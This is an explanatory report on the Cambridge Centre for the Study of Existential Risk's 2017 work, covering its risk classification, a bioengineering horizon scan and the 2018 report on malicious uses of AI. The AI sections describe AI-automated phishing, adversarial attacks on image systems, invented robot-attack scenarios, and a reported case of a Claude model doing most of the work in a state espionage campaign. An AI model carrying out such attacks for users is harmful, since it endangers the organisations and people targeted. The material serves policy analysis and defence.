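# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2017: biological, AI and environmental risk

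## The centre in 2017: people, money and the risks it studied

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge research centre whose staff study threats to civilisation and human survival, and ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. It had no postdoctoral researchers until September 2015. By 2017 its first large grants had paid for a team, which was beginning to publish work on biological, AI and environmental risk. Several of that year's projects had started in 2016, and some were not published until 2018.

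Price and Tallinn had met in a Copenhagen cab in 2011, where they talked about global catastrophes and how much more research the subject needed. They then teamed up with Rees, who had published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Tallinn recalled at a tenth-anniversary panel that the founders had somewhat different visions for the centre. One was to have strong links to the UK government, another was to give the topic more weight in the world, and a third was to do deep academic research (CSER, 2021). He also thought that the field in 2011 was short of money, talent and reputation, and that academics would not commit to it until it had all three.

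According to CSER's *About us* page, its founders wanted to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". Early press coverage did not always help the centre's image. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the first postdocs, told the anniversary panel that articles about "supermen saving the world" came out in *Wired* in her first week. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project.

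### Catastrophic and existential risk

CSER's researchers use "global catastrophic risk" for a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover, and "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain the distinction in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a 2018 collection of papers on these risks.

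Avin, Sundaram and colleagues class the Black Death as a global catastrophe in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which they prepared for a parliamentary committee after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun. The plague killed a large share of the people it reached, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the societies it struck rebuilt and went on developing. A catastrophe can be existential without causing extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, gave an example in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's main funders: a nuclear war that people survive on a planet so damaged that they struggle to rebuild civilisation.

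The lower limit of the catastrophic class is vague. The evidence to Parliament cites one threshold of 10 per cent of the human population and another of 10 million deaths. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the first is about 75 times higher than the second. The definition of existential risk creates a greater difficulty for research, because no such event can have happened before and researchers therefore cannot calculate a rate from past cases. This is largely why the centre's 2017 work relied on pooled expert judgement, workshops, conceptual argument and comparisons between countries.

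The centre also had to choose which risks to study. Ó hÉigeartaigh concentrated on technology and human pressure on the planet because large natural disasters are rare and their rate is not changing much, while human power over the environment is growing. He cited a supervolcanic eruption 70,000 years ago that he said nearly wiped out humanity. This example is weaker than his argument, since he and Currie note that scientists still dispute both the size of the population crash and the eruption's part in it.

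### Staff and money

Once the money came, the team grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight by August 2016, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). Shahar Avin was working on a classification of catastrophic risks, Yang Liu on decision theory (the theory of rational choice) for advanced AI, and Bonnie Wintle on horizon scanning, a structured search for little-known developments that could later matter greatly. Catherine Rhodes studied the governance of biotechnology, Julius Weitzdörfer disaster law, Simon Beard the ethics of population and future generations, and Adrian Currie the way scientific culture deals with extreme risk. Tatsuya Amano was due to start work on environmental risk that September. CSER had also spun off the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 with £10 million over ten years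 to study AI.

That list includes many philosophers and social scientists for a centre concerned with risks from viruses and AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed this partly to the kinds of grants that the founders' leadership and reputation had enabled the centre to win, and he expected later funding to bring in more scientists. He also complained that most of the grants did not allow the centre to hire administrators, so researchers had too little help with running projects, communications and fundraising.

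The main grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for a programme called "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". The foundation's project page lists the award as $2,744,668, from October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director. The case for the programme was that new technologies might put catastrophic power into "dangerously few human hands" or, with AI, take it out of human hands altogether, and that scientists had given such risks little serious attention. The plan was to start with a rough model of what studying and managing these risks would take, carry out parts of it, and correct the model based on what worked. The programme also aimed to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. Its aims were broad enough to cover both a horizon scan of biological engineering and papers on whether a person can assign a probability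 to her own future choice.

In its quarterly report for April, CSER (2017) announced that it had appointed Haydn Belfield as academic project manager, the kind of post Ó hÉigeartaigh had said the centre lacked. It had also won a grant to extend its work on biological risk and the regulation of biotechnology, and was preparing to move office. Over the winter its staff had run workshops on AI risk scenarios, biological risks, geoengineering and decision theory.

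The centre's annual budget is uncertain. In December 2017 an outside reviewer writing for donors estimated it at around $750,000, with a little under half going to AI risk. But the Templeton award alone, spread evenly over its three years, comes to about $915,000 a year, so either the centre spent the award unevenly or the estimate was low. The reviewer expected the current grants to run out in 2019, after which CSER would need new money to continue. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh had given the date as September 2018, so fundraising had postponed the problem without solving it. Years later the centre still depended on outside donors for its most senior post. Support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for a five-year directorship from July 2023, according to the institute's grant page, *University of Cambridge*.

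CSER's output increased, and it counted seventeen papers and a book for the six months to May 2018. It highlighted publications on emerging issues in bioengineering, the malicious use of AI, and environmental governance, as well as its support for the Cambridge students who launched a parliamentary group for future generations.

### A common scheme for unlike risks

Avin's classification was the closest CSER had to a shared theory of these subjects, which have little in common on the surface. He was already working on it in the summer of 2016. In May 2017 he, Wintle and four other colleagues submitted the paper, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, to the journal *Futures*, which accepted it in February 2018. According to the paper, earlier researchers had mostly taken one hazard at a time and traced a path from it to mass death. The new scheme starts from what must go wrong before any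 hazard becomes a global catastrophe.

A catastrophe requires the failure of a critical system, which the paper defines as a system or process whose disturbance, past some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven groups, from lowest to highest: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The higher groups rely on the lower ones. Food supply and health care, which are near the top, keep the population at its present size, and their collapse can do more harm than the disturbance that caused it.

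The failure also has to spread, because a crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe. Dust can spread naturally through the atmosphere, while other threats spread through human networks such as air routes or the internet. Some threats are replicators, which copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and, in a looser sense, ideas.

Finally, people have to fail to prevent or contain the damage. The scheme divides these failures into four levels: the individual, relations between individuals, the institution, and anything beyond a single institution, such as international agreements.

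In the paper, Avin and colleagues sketch a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident. If the escaped organism is a modified influenza virus, the first critical system affected is anatomical, because the virus damages vital organs and kills a large proportion of its hosts. It spreads as a biological replicator, helped by airports and other transport hubs and by dispersal through air and water. If enough people fall ill or stay at home, hospitals and utilities may falter too.

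The third dimension covers why the virus escaped and why nobody stopped it. A technician may have lacked skill or misjudged the danger. The laboratory may have had too few staff, or incentives that rewarded speed over care. Outside monitoring and enforcement may have been too weak to catch either fault. A pandemic that starts in animals because a government spent too little on veterinary surveillance could be just as lethal and spread by the same routes. It would match the laboratory outbreak on the first two dimensions but differ on the third, and it would need a different remedy because better laboratory inspection would not prevent it.

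The paper applies the first two dimensions to eight scenarios: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the shock that could follow if a geoengineering scheme to cool the planet suddenly stopped. Avin and colleagues place these in a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms and look for squares that several scenarios share. The clearest overlap is the loss of sunlight, since an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky for long enough to ruin harvests. Ways of producing food without photosynthesis would help in all three cases, and may therefore deserve more attention than a study of any one of them would suggest.

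This is a useful way to notice things, and I would not ask much more of it than that.

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap alone cannot set priorities, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter and the grid includes none of them. The shading of each square depends on which scenarios go into the grid, and they chose the paper's eight because they were familiar and plausible. They also filled in the grid themselves, and recommend that experts on each system do so in future. They left out the third dimension, which matters most in the laboratory example, because it would split every scenario into many finer ones.

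In the same collection, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted the same risks for a different purpose, colour-coding them by severity and probability to help policymakers. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh regard the two approaches as complementary. CSER kept using the scheme. Its evidence to Parliament from around 2021 applies the same three steps to a disease outbreak, and the headnote to Avin, Wintle and colleagues' *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2024 reprint, credits the scheme with framing much of the centre's research. Both are the centre's own publications, so they are better evidence of the scheme's influence inside CSER than outside it.

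### The first conference, and what came later

Avin and colleagues had presented the classification at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, according to CSER's page for *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. The conference met at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, advertised it as a chance for a fast-growing community to ask where to direct its efforts. AI, environmental damage and bioengineering had a day each. According to the University of Cambridge programme, each day was to cover the current understanding of the risks, past attempts to deal with them, and what the communities involved should do next. CSER noted on the release of the *Futures* special issue that Currie edited that many of its fifteen papers began at the conference. The conference became a biennial CSER event.

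CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, has directed CSER since March 2025, according to her University of Cambridge staff page, *Sonja Amadae*. In 2026 CSER launched an open course and textbook on nuclear weapons, described in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, CSER's partner in much of the 2017 work, closed on 16 April 2024. Its host faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and then declined to renew its remaining staff's contracts.

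## Structured expert judgement: the scan of biological engineering

Biological engineering applies engineering methods to living things, for example to make yeast produce a medicine. Researchers who study its extreme risks lack past cases and cannot be sure which technologies to worry about, so CSER ran a horizon scan of the field. Bonnie Wintle led the work over five months, including a workshop on 3 November 2016, according to CSER, which organised it with FHI and Cambridge's Synthetic Biology Strategic Research Initiative. The results appeared in the journal *eLife* on 14 November 2017 as Wintle, Boehm and colleagues' *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*.

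The method came from conservation, where William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, had designed it. He also ran the November workshop. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, the fifth in an annual series, describes the aim as finding threats and opportunities "not well recognized within a particular field". That scan drew attention to gene editing as a way to control invasive species and disease-carrying insects, which soon became an active line of research.

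Sutherland's procedure borrows from the Delphi technique, a way of pooling expert judgement in which people score anonymously, discuss, and score again. Because scoring is private, a junior researcher need not defer to a professor, and the discussion lets people who know a subject inform those who do not. CSER's AI workshop used experts much less formally.

### From 70 issues to 20

The 27 participants worked in universities, industry, policy and security, and each sent in short summaries of two to five issues. The organisers first had to decide how broad an issue should be. Broad topics tend to score well because they contain many smaller ones, but a topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" is too vague to help anyone make a decision. They therefore circulated one example at five levels of detail. Dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for good or harm, was too broad, and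 a single American symposium on whether to pause certain risky experiments was too narrow. The changing regulation of those experiments was about right.

The organisers merged duplicates and sent round the remaining 70 issues without names. Each participant gave every issue between 1 and 1000 points for "suitability", which combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society over roughly the next 20 years. This single score was ambiguous, because a 600 could mean a likely development of modest importance or an unlikely one of great importance. Participants also marked which issues they had already heard of.

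People use such scales differently, so the organisers converted the points to Z scores. For each participant they subtracted that person's own average from each score and divided the result by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An invented case with two raters and three issues shows the effect:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, points | 900 | 800 | 700 |
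| Rater B, points | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Mean points | 500 | 650 | 500 |
| Rater A, Z score | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Rater B, Z score | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Mean Z score | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 |

Rater A's scores average 800 with a standard deviation of about 82, and rater B's average 300 with a standard deviation of about 163. Issues 1 and 3 tie on raw points, because A prefers issue 1 by 200 points and B prefers issue 3 by 200. But 200 points is A's whole range and only half of B's, so A's preference is larger in Z scores, which puts issue 1 ahead. The conversion can mislead if A really thought the three issues nearly equal, because it would then enlarge A's small differences to the size of B's large ones.

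The organisers ranked the issues by mean Z score. Before dropping the lower-ranked ones, they let participants keep any they wanted to discuss, which saved two. One more issue, added late, brought the shortlist to 34. Two or three participants then looked into each issue. Most of them were not specialists in it and had not proposed it, so that the workshop would hear from someone other than its proposer.

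In Cambridge the group discussed the issues one by one and then scored them again in private. During the discussion, participants could see what share of the group had already heard of each issue. The group merged two of the top 20 issues because one was an example of the other, and added the issue ranked 21st. It also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside biological engineering, with an issue ranked slightly lower.

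### The final list

| When most relevant | Issues |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture for biofuels; enhanced photosynthesis in crops; new kinds of gene drive (genetic changes that spread through a wild population); human genome editing; growing defence agency research |
| 5 to 10 years | 3D-printed body parts and tissue engineering; therapies using the body's microbes; vaccines and medicines grown in plants; illegal drugs from engineered organisms; altered genetic codes as "firewalls"; automated tools for biological design and testing; biology as an information science; information security in automated laboratories; effects of the Nagoya Protocol; corporate espionage and biocrime |
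| Over 10 years | New makers of pharmaceuticals; adaptable technologies for responding to pandemics; problems with managing biological risk by species name; new ownership models in biotechnology; protecting the infrastructure of the bioeconomy |

Wintle and colleagues added the time bands late, after the journal's reviewers asked for priorities. The reviewers invited the team to imagine having five minutes to tell a research funder how to spend an extra $50 million. The team declined to rank the issues because the final scores were so close, and instead grouped them by how soon each could measurably affect risks to society, which they admit is a "subjective and fuzzy measure".

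The participants left extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent off the list because bioengineers already discussed them widely. They dropped other issues as too broad, too improbable or too far off. Wintle and colleagues stress that they did not think the omitted issues less important. The list is therefore not a ranking of existential risks, or even of biological ones. The plausibility test also made existential risks less likely to be included, since most are improbable in any one decade. Several of the twenty issues, such as better crops, are chiefly opportunities.

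### How far the experts agreed

Wintle and colleagues' figures support their description of the agreement among participants as "statistically highly significant", but not as "substantial". Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 when a group's rankings have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical, was 0.150 in the first round. The median Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of participants was 0.112, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones.

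These two results are consistent. A group of *m* people forms *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 210 pairs in the analysis imply 21 raters, six fewer than took part in the scan. The average correlation between pairs follows from W:

(*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1) = (21 × 0.150 − 1)/20 ≈ 0.11

With a correlation that low, one participant's ranking tells you almost nothing about another's.

The agreement is nevertheless well above chance. With 21 people scoring 70 issues, even a slight shared tendency is detectable, so the reported probability of such a result arising by chance is below one in a thousand trillion. Of the 210 pairs of scorers, 48 were significantly correlated, compared with about ten expected by chance. "Those who do agree, agree quite strongly", the team writes, but the highest correlation was only 0.463. The lowest was 0.002. With an average of 0.11 and only 70 issues, some correlations should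 have been negative, so the team may have reported them without their signs.

Averaging across the panel makes the ranking considerably more reliable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the mean ranking from a second panel of 21 similar people would correlate with the first at about 0.7. Statistical tests that the team described to its reviewers are consistent with this. Each of the top 20 issues in the first round scored significantly better than each of the bottom 23, but no issue scored significantly better than any of the six immediately below it. The scan could therefore be used to separate strong candidates from weak ones, but it gave little reason to include an issue in 18th place over one in 22nd.

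### The case against Delphi

The reviewers called the technique "a very blunt foresight instrument". They cited a 1975 review of Delphi by Harold Sackman for the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that had developed the method. Sackman found that Delphi exercises relied heavily on a loose idea of who counts as an expert, drew snap answers to ambiguous questions, confused collected opinion with systematic prediction, and gave users an exaggerated sense of precision.

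Wintle and colleagues conceded that Delphi has a mixed record. They agreed that analysing trends would probably work better for precisely defined events with past data. But they had no such data and wanted only to structure a group's judgement about many possible futures. They cited evidence that Delphi improves on ordinary meetings, and believed its benefits would carry over to this wider use.

The reply answers the charge of false precision fairly well, since the published list has no ranks. Its last step is weaker, because researchers can test a forecasting method against what happened, but no later event can show that an issue deserved 700 points for suitability. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that private scoring and organised discussion are better than letting the loudest person in a meeting decide.

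It is also unclear how far the scan went beyond issues that were already known. *Trouble on the horizon*, a 2024 review of foresight about invasive species, argues that surveys of hot topics or priority issues are not horizon scans. The *eLife* reviewers thought the list contained few surprises for people in the field, though many of its issues were little known outside it. Defence spending on synthetic biology was already large. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent $110 million in 2014, almost 60 per cent of American funding for synthetic biology that year.

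The choice of experts matters more when they agree so little. All the participants worked in Britain or the United States, and the team changed the paper's title to "a transatlantic perspective" after the reviewers complained. The team wanted future scans to include people from elsewhere, particularly China, and acknowledged that scholars and innovators outweighed industry. It had deliberately left out policymakers. CSER was less careful in its policy brief, *Emerging opportunities and risks associated with biological engineering*, which describes "an international team of experts" using a "more objective technique", although the paper calls setting priorities "an inherently subjective process".

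### A research agenda and an audience in Geneva

In March 2017, shortly before announcing its new biorisk grant, CSER held a workshop closer to the subject that the scan had left out. Lalitha Sundaram of CSER and Piers Millett of FHI led it. One part of the day was about a research agenda for global catastrophic and existential biological risks. Someone who had helped lead the development of the Ebola research agenda described how that process had worked, and participants then judged the relevance of draft questions and proposed their own. The other part was about a narrower programme to analyse extreme risks from synthetic biology systematically, in time to inform regulation. CSER reported plans but no findings, so the workshop is evidence of what the centre wanted to study.

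The scan reached diplomats that December, when member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, were meeting in Geneva. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute's programme for a two-hour side event on 6 December, lists Sundaram presenting the twenty issues after two talks from the institute, one on existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity and the other on predicting the most dangerous actors. The setting may have led some delegates to think that the twenty issues were the leading catastrophic risks.

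CSER also reports that it presented the paper to the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2018, and that academics and governance specialists praised the paper highly. CSER does not name any decision that the scan changed.

### The second scan

Three years after the first workshop, CSER repeated the exercise with a broader group. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) started with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. They reduced 83 issues to 41 and met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019 to choose the final 20. Only 25 could attend, and the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those absent, so the group that made the final choice was less international than the original one.

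The organisers also tried to make room for unlikely but serious possibilities. They secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their suggestions reached the final list, whereas two ordinary participants would have contributed about one. At the workshop, two others had the task of arguing against the prevailing view.

The new list differed a great deal from the old one. It included the malicious use of brain chemistry, the regulation of DNA databases and the influence of philanthropists on research. Kemp and colleagues attribute the change to a wider definition of bioengineering, new participants and developments in the research. All three changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to developments in the research rather than to the new definition and participants.

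Discussion also changed the scores substantially. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation works. It could equally mean that first-round scores are unstable, as one would expect given the weak agreement in 2016. The final issues were still only modestly novel, since on average 69 per cent of participants had already heard of each one.

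Kemp and colleagues defend the method better than the 2017 paper did. They cite a review of a long-running Delphi study in health that was right about 14 of 18 developments, and early studies in which their version of the technique did well against prediction markets. They also acknowledge that Delphi is hard to evaluate because researchers apply it inconsistently.

A related exercise in summer 2019 included government participants, who were missing from the first scan. The 41 experts from academia, industry and government submitted 450 questions about British biosecurity and narrowed them to 80, according to *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021). One question was whether social media data should be used to help detect new diseases.

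### What became of the issues

The first time band ended in 2022. Wintle and colleagues had not specified what would count as an issue becoming relevant, so nobody can score their timing strictly, but some placements look better than others. Kemp and colleagues report that field trials of enhanced photosynthesis had raised plant mass by about 20 per cent by 2018. Engineered carbon capture came to look more distant, and in 2020 they put closely related work more than ten years off. The clearest timing error was placing adaptable technologies for pandemics in the band beyond ten years, even though the issue had scored highest in the first round in 2016. Covid-19 arrived just over two years after publication, and many of the early vaccine candidates came from technology developed for other diseases.

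**Human genome editing**, from the first band, raises the question of where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and who decides when countries disagree. Editing a patient's body cells affects only that patient, whereas changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. Wintle and colleagues doubted that the world would ever agree on a boundary, and worried that rich parents or ambitious states might buy advantages for their descendants. In November 2018, a year after the paper appeared, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. (Kemp and colleagues misdate this to late 2019.)

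Gene editing has since become more precise. In 2025 a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder received a customised treatment using base editing, which can alter DNA without cutting both strands, according to the Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* reports that scientists at Columbia University have now used the technique on human embryos, avoiding the chromosome damage that the older method causes. Better safety removes one objection to editing embryos but does not settle who should be allowed to do it. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* adds a medical argument in favour: patients successfully treated with gene editing can still pass the harmful mutation to their children. It describes the ethical debate as far from settled.

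**Genetic data under the Nagoya Protocol** was in the middle band. The protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, came into force in 2014 and is meant to give countries a fair share of the benefits when others use their plants, animals and microbes. It was written for physical samples, but a laboratory can now download a genetic sequence and order the DNA from a supplier without any sample crossing a border. Companies can avoid the protocol if countries have no claim on such data, but if countries do have a claim, researchers may have to trace the origin of every sequence they use.

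Governments responded in 2024 with the Cali Fund, a separate scheme under the parent convention, to which companies that use genetic data would contribute. The date fits the scan's time band well. Scott (2026) reports in *Your Records Trained the Algorithm. What Did You Get Back?* that by October 2026 the fund had received $6,000, against an expected $1 billion a year. At the indicative rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a single company with sales of $6 million would pay that amount.

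Governments returned to the problem in Yerevan that month. In the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the conference president was still asking ministers whether the fund should start operating at once, and whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use the data. His draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the indicative rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, which will be in Ecuador in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

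**Automated design tools** were also in the middle band, which runs until 2027. Wintle and colleagues expected AI software to design and analyse experiments while technicians or robots carried them out. This could help countries with little biotechnology, but it would also reduce the specialist skill required and send regulators more applications, and more complex ones. By 2020 Kemp and colleagues had put two related issues, automated laboratories for hire and the design of proteins for a chosen function, in their under-five-years band. They raised a harder question about responsibility, since a laboratory that runs experiments for distant customers may not know what the experiments are for.

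**Lists of dangerous agents** fell in the last band, beyond 2027. Many biosecurity rules apply to organisms named on a list, which makes it fairly easy to know when they apply. But the danger depends on what an organism can do, and strains of one species can differ greatly. An engineered organism may not fit any listed name. A list can therefore restrict harmless strains and miss harmful ones. Wintle and colleagues recommended adding descriptions of dangerous traits to the names, though regulators would then need a reliable way to recognise those traits. The issue did not make the second scan's final 20, but that scan also favoured novelty, so the omission doesn't show that governments had solved it. Progress in protein design may make the issue more pressing, since a newly designed protein has no species.

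## Workshop and argument: malicious uses of AI and decision theory

CSER's most prominent AI project of 2017 began with "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February. FHI hosted the workshop and organised it with CSER and CFI. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. It dealt with malicious use of AI, meaning deliberate use to compromise the security of people, organisations or societies. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), a report with 26 authors from 14 institutions.

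### The Oxford workshop

The topics included automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the politics of who owns and regulates advanced AI. According to CSER's notice, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) put the attendance at over 30. An appendix to the 2018 report names 36 people, including eleven from FHI or CSER, and lists no one as affiliated with a police force or government department. The list is slightly incomplete, since FHI's update also mentions one of its researchers, Sebastian Farquhar, as a participant.

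The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, mainly about risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon participants split into groups to discuss threats and scenarios, then possible defences. Some met again the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the report and sent it to all the attendees and to other experts.

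Brundage and colleagues give no vote counts, and the workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Outsiders can therefore judge the report's reasoning but cannot tell how many participants accepted it. The biological scan used anonymous Delphi scores, so its organisers could publish a measure of how weakly their experts agreed. At least 17 of the report's 26 authors had been at the workshop, so the report is not an independent check on what the group thought.

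### From the properties of AI to new threats

The report's central argument starts from general properties of AI and works out what each would do for an attacker.

| Property of AI | Example or explanation | Expected consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Software that finds flaws in programs helps both defenders and attackers | Researchers cannot simply avoid producing harmful tools |
| Efficient and scalable | A trained system works faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra copies do more work | More attackers, more attacks and more targets |
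| Able to exceed humans | Nobody could steer every drone in a swarm by hand | Attacks that were previously impossible |
| Anonymising | An attacker need not be near the victim, or even look at them | More people willing to attack, and attacks that are harder to trace |
| Quick to spread | Other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks | More people able to attack |
| Vulnerable | A few altered pixels can make a system misread a stop sign | Attacks on AI systems themselves |

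Brundage and colleagues conclude that, without adequate defences, AI will expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. They expect attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain money or information. Generic phishing messages rarely succeed but cost almost nothing to send. "Spear phishing" messages are each written for one person and work better, but they take skilled labour because somebody has to choose the victim, study their contacts and write something plausible. Attackers have therefore had to choose between many poor attempts and a few good ones, and automation weakens that trade-off.

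Automation can make it profitable to target people who were previously not worth an attacker's time. In an invented example, a tailored message takes £50 of work and one in ten succeeds. Each success costs £500, so only victims likely to yield more than that are worth pursuing. If automation cuts the work to 50p and the success rate holds, the threshold falls to £5. The threshold still falls if automated messages are somewhat less convincing, as long as the success rate drops by a smaller proportion than the cost.

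Some experimental evidence already supported this. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to match each target's interests and got many of them to click a link. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by criminals or states that used AI. They also pointed out that AI makes defence cheaper, as it had with spam filters, and they did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

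"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divided the threats into digital, physical and political security, and illustrated each with short stories. In one, an administrator who likes model trains opens a brochure that criminals have tailored to her hobby, which gives them control of a security robot. In another, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that joins a ministry's own machines and waits for the finance minister. In the political story, police detain a man because software has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs.

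The report makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and let it influence what they study. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, where companies hire "red teams" to attack their own systems. More kinds of people should join the discussion. The first two recommendations respond to a worry raised at the workshop that ill-informed politicians would regulate badly while researchers stayed silent to protect the field's reputation, and that bad regulation and silence would make each other worse.

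### What the argument can support

The report is expert argument supported by a few laboratory demonstrations and invented scenarios. Brundage and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and warn that some might not be technically possible within five years. Readers can judge whether the mechanism makes sense, but cannot use the report to decide how much to spend on countering drones rather than forged video. The broadest forecast, that malicious use would grow as AI use grew, was fairly safe. Brundage and colleagues note that criminal use of electricity and computer networks had grown in the same way.

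They also excluded accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise without any malicious actor, such as developers neglecting safety as they race one another. Several of these problems could be larger than the ones they included, which matters for a centre concerned with existential risk. Some people at the workshop thought the greatest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that control it. This view appears in an appendix to the report, in a discussion of a proposal that could make such concentration worse.

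### The record since 2018

The report covers technologies that existed in 2018 or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. The University of Cambridge's publicity piece, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, is less strict about the timeframe. It refers to the coming decade and quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's authors, on "the next five to ten years".

Brundage and colleagues' shorter timetable was somewhat early. In March 2025 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, still judged criminal use of AI to be at an early stage. But its *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) also found widespread evidence that such use was accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. It attributes the benefit to criminals partly to automation and rapid scaling, the mechanism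 Brundage and colleagues had described.

Some of their more specific suggestions have proved more accurate than their timing. They thought that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, and that software might eventually impersonate someone in a video call. Lawal and Jones's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes criminals using multilingual chatbots to manage several romance-scam victims at once, and deepfake video to obtain fraudulent bank transfers. These cases also fit the 2018 judgement that protecting people from manipulation would be harder than protecting computers from hacking.

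Automated hacking has also been used outside the laboratory. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute now tests how far AI could help criminals, which it says includes ways to "accelerate, automate, and scale crime attempts to a wider range of targets". The evidence from crime researchers is mostly about digital security and gives much less support to the report's physical scenarios.

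**Openness in publishing** was the report's most contentious subject, because machine-learning researchers usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and whether developers should share dangerous capabilities only with trusted organisations. They also discussed "central access", in which customers use a system on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. The developer can then limit how fast people use it and cut off those who misuse it. They presented these ideas as questions for research and stressed that openness had clear benefits.

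OpenAI, where three of the authors worked, soon tried something similar. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, and released the model in stages until November. From 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, through its own servers. Central access has since become usual for leading commercial models, although Meta and other developers have published models that anyone can download and run.

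Not all of this is due to the report. Companies were already adopting central access in 2018, and it lets them charge for each use. Central access has also proved to be only a partial defence. The espionage group used Claude through Anthropic's own service, which let Anthropic detect the campaign and ban the accounts, but only after the attacks had begun. The more central access succeeds, the more power it leaves with a few providers, which was the danger some of the workshop's participants feared most.

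### Evidence to Parliament

Before the workshop, CSER, FHI and two other organisations made a joint written submission to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). On 19 July 2017 Avin spoke at a parliamentary meeting, chaired by Martin Rees, on how to make AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists the other speakers as Nick Bostrom of FHI, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former White House technology official.

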